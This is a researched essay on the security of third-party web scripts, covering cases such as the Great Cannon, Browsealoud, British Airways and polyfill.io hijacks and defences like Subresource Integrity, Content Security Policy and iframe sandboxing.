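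Browser makers probably achieved more against malicious adverts than the ad networks did. In 2011 an advert could often infect a computer through a flaw in the browser, without a click. Confiant found that such attacks became rarer in 2016 and 2017, and attributed the decline to the spread of browser sandboxes, Chrome's ban on Flash adverts and the end of Angler, a popular attack kit. Attackers moved to forced redirects, which still have to trick the visitor into doing something. Google then announced that Chrome would block those redirects from January 2018.

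Malicious adverts remained common, though. Confiant's *MAQ Index 2026* (2026) covers more than a trillion impressions in 2025 on tens of thousands of well-known sites. About 0.75% of them, or one in 133, were dangerous or highly disruptive, the highest rate Confiant has recorded. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1% from 2014, because Confiant counted views instead of distinct adverts and its category is broader than malware. Confiant also has a commercial interest in the result. However, according to its *MAQ Index H1 2025* (2025), the company's software measures adverts as real visitors receive them, so cloaking should fool it less often than it fools a scanner in a data centre. Confiant's *The MAQ 2025 Midyear Index is here* (2025) names cloaking as the fastest-rising threat, ahead of redirects, and attributes nearly half of all bad adverts to phishing and scams.

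The evidence suggests that limiting what an advert could do worked better than trying to keep bad buyers out. Malicious adverts kept appearing, but more of them worked only if the victim took some action.

### The attack on Adform in July 2026

Attackers can also compromise an ad company itself. *Adform ad-tech script hijacked to swap cryptocurrency wallet addresses* (teiss) reports that Adform, a Danish firm, has about 1,800 customers and helps show 1.5 billion adverts a day. In July 2026 attackers altered a script that customers' pages load from Adform's own domain. If a visitor copied a cryptocurrency address while such a page was open, the script could replace it with the attackers' address, so that the visitor's next payment went to them. *Online advertising giant Adform was hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the script repeated the replacement every three seconds.

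Adform's *Security Incident* (2026) dates the first malicious activity to 23:49 on 26 July. The company noticed something suspicious about three hours later, but the script continued to reach visitors until 19:16 the next day. The code ran only while an affected page was open and, as far as Adform knows, installed nothing. The attackers had changed a file that customers' pages already loaded, so they didn't have to buy an advert or get past a reviewer.

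## Hijacked script hosts, from qTip2 in 2011 to polyfill.io in 2024

Since at least 2011, attackers have hijacked scripts that many sites already load, as they did at Adform. The main cases differ in how the attackers got control of the script.

### qTip2 in 2011

qTip2 was a popular add-on for the jQuery library. On 8 December 2011, according to Nikiforakis and colleagues, attackers broke into the domain that distributed it through a flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. They modified the library, and the domain gave out the malicious version for 33 days. The attackers didn't need a flaw in qTip2 itself, because the weak point was other software at the same address.

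Hosting a local copy would have protected only the sites that already had one. A developer who downloaded qTip2 during those 33 days could have received the malicious version and kept serving it after the original was clean.

### Baidu's scripts and the attack on GitHub in 2015

In March 2015 attackers replaced scripts from Baidu, the Chinese search company, apparently without breaking into Baidu. Many sites use these scripts to show adverts or count visitors. Browsers often fetched them over unencrypted connections, so anyone who controlled a network link along the way could send back a different script.

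Citizen Lab's *China’s Great Cannon* (2015) locates the attackers' system on the links that carry internet traffic into China. The system watched for requests to certain Baidu servers. When a request was for one of the targeted scripts, the system let it through about 98.25% of the time. It intercepted the rest and answered them with its own script, which made the visitor's browser repeatedly request pages from the attackers' targets. Thousands of browsers doing this together can overload a server. The first target was GreatFire.org, a group that helps people get around Chinese censorship, and the second was its pages on GitHub.

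*A Javascript-based DDoS Attack as seen by Safe Browsing* (Provos, 2015) uses Google's scans of the web to date the attack. The first altered scripts appeared on 3 March, in what looked like a test. The full attack on GreatFire's servers began on 14 March, moved to GitHub on 25 March and stopped on 7 April.

Nobody counted the sites whose visitors took part, but GreatFire's server logs give some idea of the attack's reach. A 20-hour sample contained 16.6 million requests from 13,183 IP addresses. Two thirds of the addresses were in Taiwan and Hong Kong and almost none were in mainland China, as one would expect if the system altered traffic at the border. The 25 domains that sent the most requests all belonged to Baidu or used its services. GreatFire noticed the attack because it was the target. The owner of a site with Baidu's adverts would have struggled to reproduce the problem, because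 fewer than one request in 50 returned the malicious script.

Baidu denied that anyone had compromised its servers, and Citizen Lab's tests support the denial. When the researchers repeated a request that had drawn a malicious reply, Baidu's server answered normally. Citizen Lab attributes the system to the Chinese government because it sat on the same links as the country's censorship system at two separate internet providers, and both sent packets with the same unusual numbering. Provos would not name a culprit, but Google's scans covered only web content and couldn't have picked up this evidence.

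Provos also points out that the attack would have been impossible if the whole web had used encrypted connections. Most sites have since switched, so interception is much harder today.

### Browsealoud in February 2018

Texthelp's Browsealoud reads web pages aloud for people with dyslexia or poor eyesight. Many public bodies used it because government sites have to meet accessibility rules, and sites could add Browsealoud with one script tag.

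SecurityWeek (2018) quotes Texthelp's statement that an attacker changed one of its files at 11:14 GMT on Sunday 11 February. The added code loaded a program from a service called Coinhive, which used visitors' processors to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. Report URI's *The ICO Cryptojacking Attack* reports 4,275 affected sites, including those of the US federal courts, Manchester's city council and the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Browsealoud kept working, so the pages looked no different.

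There are two accounts of who noticed the attack, and both may be true. Helme, a security researcher who founded Report URI, says in *5 years on* that a friend got an antivirus warning on a government site about three hours into the attack. Helme traced the warning to Texthelp's file and publicised it. Texthelp's technology chief told Threatpost that the company's own automated tests had detected the change, and that the attack was active for four hours.

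Texthelp ended the attack on every site by taking one file offline. This is an advantage of remote scripts, although Hunt (2018) notes that the shutdown also removed the reading service from every site that relied on it. Some government site operators denied that the attack had affected them while their pages still pointed to the infected file.

Helme thinks the sites were lucky. With the same access, the attacker could have recorded everything visitors typed into forms on thousands of government pages, and with a little more care could have gone unnoticed for months.

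### Card skimmers at Ticketmaster and British Airways in 2018

Other attackers were already recording what people typed, for example with card skimmers, which are scripts that copy card details from a payment page and send them to a thief. By 2023, Helme considered payment pages the most common target for attackers who get a script into a site.

Ticketmaster's British site used a customer-support chatbot from a supplier, Inbenta, and ran the chatbot's script on its payment page, although the chatbot did not need card numbers. Attackers altered the script at Inbenta, and it collected card details from February to June 2018. In April, the bank Monzo noticed that many customers who reported fraud had used their cards at Ticketmaster. Inbenta said it would have advised against running the script on a payment page.

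The British Airways attack ran from 21 August to 5 September 2018, and the airline first estimated that it affected 380,000 card payments. An outsider alerted the company. The attackers had broken into the airline's systems and added a skimmer, a few lines long, to the end of its own copy of Modernizr, a widely used JavaScript library. The skimmer sent payment details to baways.com, a domain the attackers had registered. Because British Airways served the file itself, no third-party host was hijacked, although the case is often listed with those where one was. Self-hosting a script removes the risk from the provider's server, but attackers can still change the script on the site's own server.

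### The sale of polyfill.io

A polyfill is JavaScript that gives an old browser a feature it lacks. cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026) says Andrew Betts built the polyfill.io service at the Financial Times in 2014. A site added one script tag, and the service checked each visitor's browser and sent only the polyfills it needed. The service was free, and hundreds of thousands of sites came to use it. Around 2023 the newspaper handed the project to Jake Champion, its long-time maintainer.

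In February 2024 a little-known company, Funnull, bought the polyfill.io domain and the project's GitHub account. The sites that used the service had no say in the sale, and their script tags now gave Funnull full access to their pages. Willison (2024), in *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites*, quotes Betts telling site owners to "remove it IMMEDIATELY". Betts added that he had never owned the domain or had any influence over its sale. The CDN companies Fastly and Cloudflare both set up safe copies of the service that month. The warning and the safe copies were therefore available about four months before the attack became public.

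Cloudflare's records show browsers loading scripts from addresses linked to the attack from 8 June. On 25 June the security firm Sansec made the attack public. Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) includes the decoded text of one malicious script, which sent people to a sports betting site. On most websites it chose its victims as follows:

- It ran only on phones and tablets, and stopped if it found a cookie that marked the visitor as a site administrator.
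- It selected everyone who had arrived by a link from another site. It selected other visitors at random, with a chance of 20% between 4 and 7 in the morning, 15% between 2 and 4, and 10% at any other time.
- If the page contained a visitor counter such as Google Analytics, it waited two seconds before doing anything. Sansec presumes that this kept the redirects out of the site's statistics.
- For the selected visitors, it loaded a second script from googie-anaiytics.com, a lookalike of Google's address, and redirected them only if that script gave the go-ahead.

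A developer who checked the site from a desktop computer would have seen nothing wrong. Malicious advertising uses much the same tricks, but polyfill.io had always sent different code to different browsers, so a difference between two visitors' scripts was no reason for suspicion. Other malicious versions may therefore have gone unrecorded. Sansec thought this likely, although the public samples contain only redirects.

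### How other companies stopped it

On the day Sansec published its findings, Google began blocking adverts for online shops that used polyfill.io. This protected people who would have clicked on the adverts and gave the shops a strong reason to remove the script tag.

Cloudflare relays web pages for millions of sites, so it could change the tags itself. Within about two days of Sansec's report, it was rewriting links to polyfill.io to point to its own safe copy. It did this automatically for customers on its free plan, who it thought were less likely to react quickly, and let paying customers turn it on with a click. The rewriting skipped any page with a Content Security Policy, because the policy might have blocked the new address and broken the page, so some of the more careful sites had to fix their tags by hand.

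Cloudflare decided against blocking the domain outright. By some estimates nearly 4% of all websites used it, and the company feared widespread outages.

The registrar, Namecheap, put polyfill.io on hold on 27 June, which cut off the script everywhere, including on sites whose owners had never heard of the problem. The hold came at least 19 days after the first activity in Cloudflare's records.

### 100,000 sites or 490,000

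Most news reports repeated Sansec's figure of more than 100,000 sites. cside, which sells script monitoring, attributes that figure to a search limit. Researchers had searched for the polyfill.io tag with PublicWWW, a search engine for web page source code that stops at 100,000 results by default. When cside searched past the limit, it found more than 490,000 websites. Censys, a company that scans the internet, separately counted 384,773 hosts on 2 July 2024.

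Hosts and websites are different units, so the last two figures needn't match. Given those figures and Cloudflare's mention of several hundred thousand websites, 100,000 looks like a minimum. But all of these figures count sites that carried the tag. The number of people the script redirected is unknown, though it was probably a small share of all visitors because the script applied so many filters.

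Sansec found that the same operator had also spread malware through other script hosts, including BootCDN and Staticfile, since at least June 2023, well before the purchase of polyfill.io. ITPro reports that an accidentally uploaded settings file helped researchers trace the attacks to a single source.

### Funnull after the attack

On 29 May 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Funnull and one of its administrators, Liu Lizhi, mainly for selling internet addresses to criminals. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, Funnull bought the addresses in bulk from large cloud companies, and the criminals' fake investment sites had cost American victims over $200 million. The announcement doesn't name polyfill.io, but it says that in 2024 Funnull bought a code repository used by web developers and altered it to send visitors to scam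 and gambling sites. Some of the gambling sites were linked to Chinese criminal money laundering, which suggests that Funnull wanted the traffic for businesses it already served.

Hudson Rock's *How One Infostealer Infection Solved a Global Supply Chain Mystery* goes further and attributes the attack to a North Korean operative who worked for Funnull. The security firm examined data that malware had stolen from the operative's computer in August 2024, including a saved login for polyfill.io's Cloudflare account and a message from 10 June asking why the script wasn't showing. This is good evidence that the computer's user helped run the attack, but much weaker evidence that the North Korean state directed it. The Treasury's announcement doesn't mention North Korea.

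Many sites never removed the tag. On 18 May 2026, almost two years after Namecheap put the domain on hold, cside still found polyfill.io on 61,593 pages. The sites that still have the tag are in a similar position to the sites in 2012 that loaded scripts from expired domains.

### Which of these attacks a hash would have stopped

With Subresource Integrity (SRI), the browser refuses to run a script whose hash doesn't match the one in the site's page. Browsers didn't support SRI until later in 2015, so it wasn't available in the first two cases.

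| Route | Case | Would SRI have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at the script's server | qTip2 | Yes, on sites that loaded the script remotely and had the hash of a clean version |
| Break-in at the site's own systems | British Airways | Only if the attackers couldn't also change the page that held the hash |
| Interception | Baidu | Yes for replaced scripts, no for replaced pages |
| Breach of a supplier | Browsealoud, Ticketmaster | Yes, but the supplier's ordinary updates would have failed too |
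| Purchase of the domain | polyfill.io | Yes, but it would also have blocked many of the service's normal replies |

A hash could have exposed only part of the Baidu attack, because the attackers changed their method. A page on a server in Taiwan could reach a reader in Taipei without crossing the Chinese border, so a hash in that page would have stayed intact and exposed a false script. Provos found that the attackers stopped replacing scripts on 20 March but went on altering Baidu's own web pages. A hash could not have protected those pages, because anyone who can replace an unencrypted page can also remove the hash.

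Helme is technically right that SRI would have stopped the Browsealoud attack, but Hunt explains why the sites would have found it hard to use. Some providers give each version of a script its own address and never change the file, so its hash stays valid. Texthelp kept one address and changed the file at will, and in a comment at the top of the file it told customers not to host their own copies if they wanted support. With a hash in the tag, Browsealoud would have stopped working at Texthelp's next update.

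Texthelp adopted a form of SRI in about 2020. Its first script, whose tag had no hash, fetched the hash of a second script from Texthelp's server and then loaded that script with the SRI check on. Helme points out that this achieves nothing, because an attacker who controls the server can change both the script and its hash.

For polyfill.io, Willison wrote that SRI "doesn't work here" because the service sent different scripts to different browsers. cside later explained more precisely that the browser would have rejected Funnull's altered script, but also every legitimate version whose hash the site hadn't listed. Keeping that list up to date for each browser would have been a lot of work for a service whose appeal was that it needed no upkeep. Deleting the tag, as Betts advised, was far easier, and few sites would have missed the service, because modern browsers already had nearly all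 the features it supplied.

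## How the web tried to check and confine outside scripts

A site that runs an outside script can check that the file is the one it expects and limit what the script can do. Browsers have features for both, and researchers have built many more. Most of these defences work well on scripts that stay the same and need little access to the page. Advertising and tracking scripts, which are among the most common, often change and need more access.

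### The browser's hash check

To use SRI, a developer calculates the hash of a script and writes it into the tag. W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), the current draft of the standard, gives this example (with the hash shortened here):

```html
<script src="https://example.com/example-framework.js"
        integrity="sha384-Li9vy3DqF8tn..."
        crossorigin="anonymous"></script>
```

The prefix sha384 names the algorithm that produced the hash. When the browser reaches this tag, it does the following:

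1. It requests the file from example.com. The `crossorigin` setting tells it not to send cookies. As MDN's *Subresource Integrity* explains, the server's reply must include a header that allows other sites to read the file, or the check can't go ahead.
2. It reads the integrity attribute and ignores any hash whose algorithm it doesn't recognise. If the developer has listed several hashes, it keeps those made with the strongest algorithm.
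3. It calculates the hash of the file it has just downloaded.
4. If the result matches one of the remaining hashes, it runs the script. Otherwise it refuses and treats the download as failed. The page can respond to the failure by loading a copy from somewhere else.

SRI needs some cooperation from the provider, which must send the header in step 1. In step 2, if the browser recognises none of the algorithms, it runs the script as though the tag had no hash. W3C chose this so that sites could adopt new algorithms without breaking older browsers, but as a result, a developer who mistypes "sha384" turns off the check without seeing an error.

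Chrome has supported SRI since October 2015. Safari and Microsoft's Edge followed only in spring 2018, according to Web Platform DX's *Subresource integrity*.

### Scripts that change

A hash is useful only while the file stays the same. Nikiforakis and colleagues measured how often popular scripts change to estimate the work of maintaining local copies. They took the 1,000 scripts that sites included most often and were able to download 803. When they downloaded each script three times within an hour, about 4% were different every time, probably because the server inserted the date or a random value. Over the following week, 10.21% of the monitored scripts changed: 6.97% once, 1.86% twice and 1.36% at least three times.

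The researchers thought that inspecting the changed scripts every week was worth doing for the extra security. That may be true of local copies, since an outdated copy usually keeps working until somebody replaces it. With a hash, however, the script stops working for every visitor as soon as the provider updates it. Suppose a page has ten outside scripts with hashes, and each has a 10.21% chance of changing in a given week. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one script stops working that week is 1 − 0.8979^10, or about 66%. With five scripts, it is about 42%.

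A larger study, *On the Integrity of Cross-Origin JavaScripts* by Ruohonen, Salovaara and Leppänen, took 35,417 outside scripts from 10,000 popular domains and downloaded each one daily for ten days in March and April 2018. About 31% changed at least once, and a sizeable minority of all scripts were different every day. The 31% is higher than the 2012 figure, probably because this study ran for longer, included less popular scripts and kept those that change on every download. Only 0.34% of the scripts had a hash in any of the tags that loaded them.

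Ruohonen and colleagues could predict whether a script would change with about 85% accuracy, mostly from features of its web address. For example, scripts changed more often if their address contained the name of the site loading them. Scripts on a common ad-blocking list also changed slightly more often. The researchers concluded that advertising and tracking scripts are especially likely to change, and that many sites therefore can't use SRI on them. The ad-blocking result alone is fairly weak evidence that these scripts change more, but the pattern in the addresses also supports that conclusion.

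The check also can't distinguish a good change from a bad one. A security fix, a new button colour and a card skimmer all change the hash. A site that keeps the old hash is safe from the skimmer but doesn't get the fix.

### Scripts that load other scripts

The hash in a script tag covers only the file that tag loads. If that file adds another script tag to the page, as Google Analytics' installation code did, the second script runs unchecked unless the first supplies a hash for it. The site's developer can't add the hash because the second tag doesn't exist until the first script runs.

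One solution is to require hashes for the whole page. Braun (2016), in *New CSP directive to make Subresource Integrity mandatory (`require-sri-for`)*, demonstrated a setting in a test version of Firefox that blocked any script or stylesheet without a hash. According to CentralCSP's *require-sri-for*, browser makers abandoned the idea because it would have broken too many pages.

It came back in 2025 as a separate header called Integrity-Policy. Weiss (2025), in *Intent to Implement and Ship*, proposed it for Chrome on behalf of the online shop platform Shopify, because developers had no way to be sure that SRI covered all of their scripts. A site turns it on as follows:

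`Integrity-Policy: blocked-destinations=(script)`

The browser then blocks every outside script that the page requests without a hash, including scripts that other scripts try to add. With a report-only version of the header, the browser blocks nothing but reports to the site what it would have blocked. Helme recommends starting with that version, since few developers know which of their scripts lack a hash. Chrome had the feature by July 2025, and Mozilla added it to Firefox 145, though without the reports.

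Almost no sites use the header yet. CentralCSP's *State of the Web 2026* (2026), a scan of 521,442 domains by a company that sells policy monitoring, found it on ten. Five of those used just the report-only version.

Integrity-Policy also has a loophole, because the browser checks that a script tag has a hash but not where the hash came from. The second Browsealoud script would therefore have satisfied the policy, even though its hash came from Texthelp's own server.

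### Checking the signer instead of the file

WICG's *Signature-based Integrity*, a newer proposal, tries to make integrity checks work for scripts that change. It calls hash checks an excellent defence that is brittle in practice, because a page and its scripts would have to update at exactly the same time. Under the proposal, the developer puts the provider's public key in the script tag instead of a hash. The provider signs each new version with the matching private key, and the browser runs only versions with a valid signature.

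The provider can then update the script whenever it likes, but the site gets a weaker guarantee, because it knows who signed the script without necessarily having reviewed the code. A signature would stop an attacker who broke into the provider's server without getting the key, or who registered the provider's expired domain. It wouldn't stop a provider that turned malicious, or a buyer who acquired the key along with the business, as could have happened with polyfill.io. If someone stole the key, every site that used the script would have to edit its tags.

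Chrome has supported these signatures since September 2025, but Web Platform DX's *Signature-based resource integrity* lists no support in Firefox or Safari.

### A quarter of pages use SRI somewhere

Web Almanac's *Security*, a chapter of the same annual survey that counted third parties, found SRI on 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages in 2025, both up about 2.5 points from a year earlier. A page counts if even one of its scripts or stylesheets has a hash, so the share of all scripts that browsers check must be much lower. The median coverage per page fell slightly over that year.

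About 35% of the protected scripts came from one Google address, www.gstatic.com, and another 9% or so from Cloudflare's visitor counter. Most of the other common sources were CDNs, which often supply a tag with the hash already in it. Much of this adoption therefore probably comes from a few providers including hashes in the code they hand out, rather than from each site deciding to check its scripts.

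### Lists of allowed sources

Content Security Policy (CSP) restricts where a page's scripts can come from. A site sends a header with the page, such as:

`Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' https://cdn.example.com`

With this policy, the browser runs script files only from the site itself and from cdn.example.com. It would block a script from a misspelled domain such as googlesyndicatio.com, unless the developer had made the same mistake in the policy. But as Nikiforakis and colleagues point out, it doesn't stop a malicious file from an allowed host.

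Even when a source list allows a malicious file, it can block scripts that the file tries to load from unlisted addresses. The altered Browsealoud script loaded its mining program from Coinhive, and the polyfill.io script needed a second script from googie-anaiytics.com before it redirected anyone. A source list without those two addresses would have blocked the mining program and the second script. Attackers can get around this by putting all of their code in the first file.

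Other parts of a policy limit where a page can send data. The skimmer at British Airways sent card details to baways.com, which a suitable policy would have blocked. Very few sites set one up. Only 97 of the domains CentralCSP scanned passed its test for this kind of protection. Even a strict policy has to allow the services the page needs, and a thief may be able to open an account with one of them and collect the data there.

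### Inline scripts and nonces

CSP mainly targets a different attack, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code into the text of the page itself. This can happen if a shop displays customers' reviews without removing any script tags they contain. The browser receives the attacker's code from the shop's own server, so a list of hosts can't exclude it.

A policy that restricts scripts therefore blocks all inline scripts, which are scripts whose code is in the page and not in a separate file. Unfortunately, many sites depend on inline scripts of their own, and outside companies often supply their products as a few lines to paste into the page. A developer can allow these scripts in two main ways:

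- The keyword `unsafe-inline` allows all inline scripts, including an attacker's.
- A nonce is a random value that the server creates afresh each time it sends the page. The server puts the nonce in the policy and in the tag of every script that it wants to run. Attackers can't predict the value, so the browser blocks their scripts.

A nonce does much less against a hijacked provider. If a shop puts one in the tag for an outside library, the browser will run whatever the library's host sends. Some sites also use the `strict-dynamic` keyword, which lets an approved script load more scripts. This makes a policy much easier to maintain on a page with advertising, but it also extends approval to companies the site didn't choose.

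Source lists can also include hosts that attackers can exploit. Of the 118,078 domains on which CentralCSP found a policy, 22.5% allowed a host with a known JSONP endpoint, a type of address that returns a script partly written by whoever requests it. An attacker who can add a tag to the page can use such an address to run code from an approved host. About 11% of the domains allowed a shared host, where strangers can also publish files.

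### Why one survey reports 92% and another 46.8%

Surveys consistently find that roughly a fifth of sites have a Content Security Policy (CSP), but they seem to disagree about how many of those policies use `unsafe-inline` to allow all inline scripts. Web Almanac reports 92%, while Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* reports 46.8%.

| Survey | Policies counted | With `unsafe-inline` | With a nonce |
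|---|---|---|---|
| Web Almanac, 2025 | Only those with a script-src rule | 92% | about 20% |
| Report URI, June 2026 | All 170,057 policies found | 46.8% | 24.7% |
| CentralCSP, August 2026 | All policies, on 118,078 domains | 37.1% | 5.4% |

The figures differ mainly because Report URI's total includes policies that have no rules for scripts, and Web Almanac's leaves them out. Many policies are of this kind. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026), which uses the same data as Report URI, found that 45.9% of policies control which sites can put the page in a frame, and that 32.7% make the browser switch insecure requests to encrypted ones. A policy that does only these things has no reason to mention inline scripts.

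CentralCSP's data allow a rough check of this explanation. Only 39.4% of the domains with a policy had a script-src rule. If 92% of those rules contained `unsafe-inline`, that would be about 36% of all domains with a policy, close to the 37.1% that CentralCSP counted. Report URI's figure would fit if about half of its policies had a script-src rule. These estimates are rough because `unsafe-inline` can also appear in a policy's rules for styles. The nonce figures differ by more than the denominators can explain, and the reason isn't clear.

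The 92% is more relevant for judging how well sites use CSP to control scripts, though it makes the policies look slightly worse than they are. Browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` in some cases, such as when the policy also contains a nonce, but only about a fifth of these policies have nonces, so the keyword probably takes effect in most of them. Even then, browsers still enforce the policy's list of allowed hosts. A policy with `unsafe-inline` is therefore a poor defence against cross-site scripting, but it can still block a script file from a misspelled domain.

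### The iframe sandbox

An iframe keeps pages from different origins apart, but the page inside it can still run scripts, open pop-ups and sometimes redirect the whole tab. An empty sandbox attribute takes away these abilities, and the browser gives the framed page an origin that matches no other page, even one from the same server. The developer can restore particular abilities by adding keywords to the attribute.

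Desmet, Nikiforakis and Van Acker describe in *Sandboxing JavaScript* how a document reader on Google's Chrome OS used this. The main page put the risky code in a frame with only the keyword `allow-scripts`. It sent the frame the material to process in a message, and the frame sent back finished HTML for the main page to display. The code in the frame couldn't read the main page. That HTML could still have contained a hostile script, so the main page also needed a CSP to stop it from running.

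Most developers add a second keyword, `allow-same-origin`, which lets the framed page keep its own normal origin so that it can use its own cookies and storage. The keyword sounds as though it gives the framed page the outer page's origin, and Web Almanac mistakenly describes it that way.

Suppose a shop embeds another company's chat window and sets both keywords. The chat window's scripts run, but they can't read the shop's page because the two origins differ. The sandbox still blocks anything else the shop hasn't allowed, such as redirecting the tab. The two keywords together defeat the sandbox only when the framed page has the same origin as the page around it. In that case, the framed page's script can reach into the outer page, remove the sandbox attribute from its own frame and reload itself without restrictions.

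Use of the sandbox attribute grew from 20.0% in 2024 to 22.7% in 2025. Among sandboxed frames on mobile pages in 2025, 98.5% had `allow-scripts` and 97.8% had `allow-same-origin`. Web Almanac counted the keywords separately, but at least 96.3% of the frames must have had both. The figures don't show how many of the framed pages came from the outer page's own origin, so they can't establish how many of the sandboxes are useless. The sandbox usually still places some restrictions on adverts and widgets from other companies.

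### Safer versions of JavaScript

Some outside scripts have to work directly with the page and so can't go in an iframe. Companies and researchers tried to make these scripts safe to run by changing the language they were written in.

ADsafe allowed only a subset of JavaScript. A checking program rejected an advert if its code used risky features, such as `eval`, which runs text as code. Adverts that passed could change the page only through functions that ADsafe provided. Facebook had a similar restricted language for outside developers. Google's Caja accepted more of the JavaScript language and translated the code on a server into a version with built-in checks. The translated code could use only the objects that the surrounding page gave it.

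These systems could confine a script very tightly, but Desmet and colleagues explain why they were hard to adopt. Existing scripts didn't work in the restricted languages, and a site couldn't make a provider such as Google rewrite its visitor-counting script. Scripts that were translated had to pass through a server first, so the provider could no longer deliver them directly to visitors. Other systems, such as ConScript and WebJail, built the restrictions into the browser, but they protected only visitors who had the modified browser.

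ADJail, which handled only adverts, ran each one on a hidden second page that contained only the parts of the real page that the site allowed the advert to read. If the advert changed something on the hidden page, ADJail copied the change to the real page, provided that the site's rules allowed it.

JSand, a research system from 2012, came closer to solving the compatibility problem. It worked in ordinary browsers and used Secure ECMAScript, a library developed by the Caja team. JSand wrapped every object a script could reach in a layer that checked the site's policy before allowing access. Google Analytics ran after one automatic change to its code, while Google Maps needed three changes and extra support for loading more scripts. Somebody still had to write the policy for each script.

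### What the 100 most popular scripts needed

Those policies are hard to write. A coarse policy either allows a script to use a feature, such as cookies, or forbids it completely, while a fine-grained policy can allow only some uses of it. With ConScript, for example, a site could let a script use `eval` to unpack data but not to run code.

Nikiforakis and colleagues tested whether coarse policies would be enough. They visited pages that used the 100 most included scripts and passed the traffic through a program that added monitoring code to each page. Whenever a script used a sensitive feature, this code recorded the chain of functions that led to it. If one script called a function in another, the researchers counted both as responsible.

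| Feature | Scripts that used it, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reading cookies | 41 |
| Writing new content into the page with `document.write` | 36 |
| Writing cookies | 30 |
| Running text as code with `eval` | 28 |
| Sending background requests | 14 |
| Reading or writing the browser's local storage | 3 |
| Finding the visitor's location | 0 |

These are minimum figures, because a script may contain code that didn't run during the test.

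The most important result is that 41 of the scripts read cookies. Sites often keep a visitor's login in a cookie, and anyone who steals it may be able to use the visitor's account. Tracking scripts read cookies to find the number that identifies a returning visitor. A coarse policy has to allow this, so it can't stop an attacker who hijacks a tracking script from reading cookies too.

Coarse policies can still be useful. None of the scripts requested the visitor's location, so a site could have blocked access to it without breaking any of them. But the researchers concluded that most scripts would need fine-grained policies, which are hard to produce automatically. Analyzing a script's code without running it misses anything the script will download later, and analyzing the script as it runs misses any code that doesn't run during the analysis. The policy may also need an update whenever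 the script changes.

The same difficulty applies to an agent's tools, because a tool that summarises email and a tool that steals it both need permission to read it.

Browsers give sites more precise control over cookies. A site can mark a cookie as HttpOnly, which hides it from all scripts while the browser still sends it to the site's server. The site can then hide its login cookie and leave a tracking cookie readable. CentralCSP found that about half of the 492,692 cookies in its scan were marked HttpOnly, though many of the others may have held nothing worth stealing. HttpOnly protects only the cookie, so a hostile script can still read whatever the page displays and send requests to the site as the visitor.

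## Why websites accepted the risk, and six forecasts

Sites loaded outside scripts because the scripts were useful and usually free. When a script went wrong, much of the harm fell on people who hadn't chosen to use it.

### Who gained and who paid

A site's owner got a visitor counter, a map or a chat window without building one, and advertising scripts brought in money. A library from a popular host could also load faster, and the provider could fix bugs without any work by the site. In return, the provider got to run its code on thousands of pages it didn't own, and often got data about their visitors.

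Visitors gained less. Nikiforakis and colleagues looked at who benefited from the ten scripts that sites included most often in 2012. Six of the ten gave visitors no direct benefit, because they counted visits, tracked people, did market research or showed adverts. Visitors benefited indirectly, since advertising pays for a lot of free content, but they had no say in which companies' scripts ran.

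They also bore much of the cost. When attackers altered the chatbot script on Ticketmaster's payment page in 2018, they potentially exposed the data of 9.4 million customers. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Ticketmaster is fined £1.25million for data breach*, known fraud affected about 60,000 Barclays cards, and Monzo had to replace about 6,000 of its own.

Incentives also differ within a company. Tag managers let marketing staff add scripts to a site from a control panel instead of editing its code. Their makers say this saves developers' time. In *The Challenge of Managing e-Commerce JavaScript*, a talk to payment security specialists, Elliott (2023) defined a tag manager as a system designed to "get information security and change control out of the way". Elliott advises Jscrambler, which sells script protection, but the complaint is plausible because the marketing department benefits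 from a new script, while the security team has to deal with any attack.

Even a security team with the power to refuse scripts would have trouble keeping up with how often they change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Evolving Web Application Supply Chain Threats* describes a 90-day study by the CDN company Akamai of more than 100,000 script requests. Only 25% of them still appeared in the final week, although some of the scripts behind the others may have just moved to new addresses.

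### Old libraries, local and remote

A site that keeps its own copy of a library has to update it. In *Thou Shalt Not Depend on Me*, Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues (2017) measured how often sites neglect this by checking the 75,000 most popular sites and 75,000 random .com sites for 72 common libraries. Of the popular sites, 37.8% used at least one library version with a known vulnerability. Not all of these sites were open to attack, since a site may never use the faulty part of a library. On the median popular site, the most outdated library was 1,177 days behind the newest release.

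The remote copies were often just as old, so this isn't a strong argument for remote scripts. On the popular sites, 38.1% of self-hosted jQuery copies were vulnerable, compared with 34.8% of those from other hosts. On the random .com sites, 62.7% of the remote copies were vulnerable, compared with 41.6% of the self-hosted ones.

The likely reason is that a script tag for a library usually names an exact version, so the host keeps sending the same file until somebody edits the tag. Some hosts also offered an address that supplied the newest version in a series, such as the latest 1.2 release. Only about 1.2% of the sites with jQuery used such an address. On the popular sites, this let 47.2% of these jQuery inclusions avoid a known vulnerability. But automatic updates conflict with SRI, and Google stopped offering them, partly because even minor versions weren't always compatible.

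Automatic updates were therefore an advantage of services such as visitor counters, but few sites got them for libraries. Most sites that loaded a library remotely took on the risk of relying on somebody else's server and still ran old code. These sites could also have used SRI most easily, because the files they loaded didn't change.

Updating a library could be hard work. Only 2.8% of the vulnerable popular sites could have fixed all their libraries with the smallest kind of update, which shouldn't break anything. The others needed at least one larger update, which might have required changes to the site's own code. None of the 12 most popular libraries had a mailing list for security announcements, so a developer might not have heard about a vulnerability.

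### Whether the choice was reasonable

Accepting the risk was probably reasonable for most sites, because the script was useful every day and any one site was rarely affected by a hijacked script. But the same choice could still be bad overall.

Suppose a script earns a shop £5,000 a year, and attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of hijacking it each year. A hijack would cost the shop £500,000, and its customers and their banks £10 million. The shop's expected loss is 0.001 × £500,000, or £500 a year, so it keeps the script. But the combined expected loss is 0.001 × £10.5 million, or £10,500 a year, which is more than the script earns. Economists call this a market failure, because the shop makes the decision while others bear most of the cost.

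Now suppose a hijack would cost the customers and banks only £1 million. The total expected loss falls to £1,500 a year, and keeping the script is worthwhile overall. The shop keeps the script in both cases, so we can't infer which case is more common from the fact that sites kept their scripts.

Three kinds of evidence could help:

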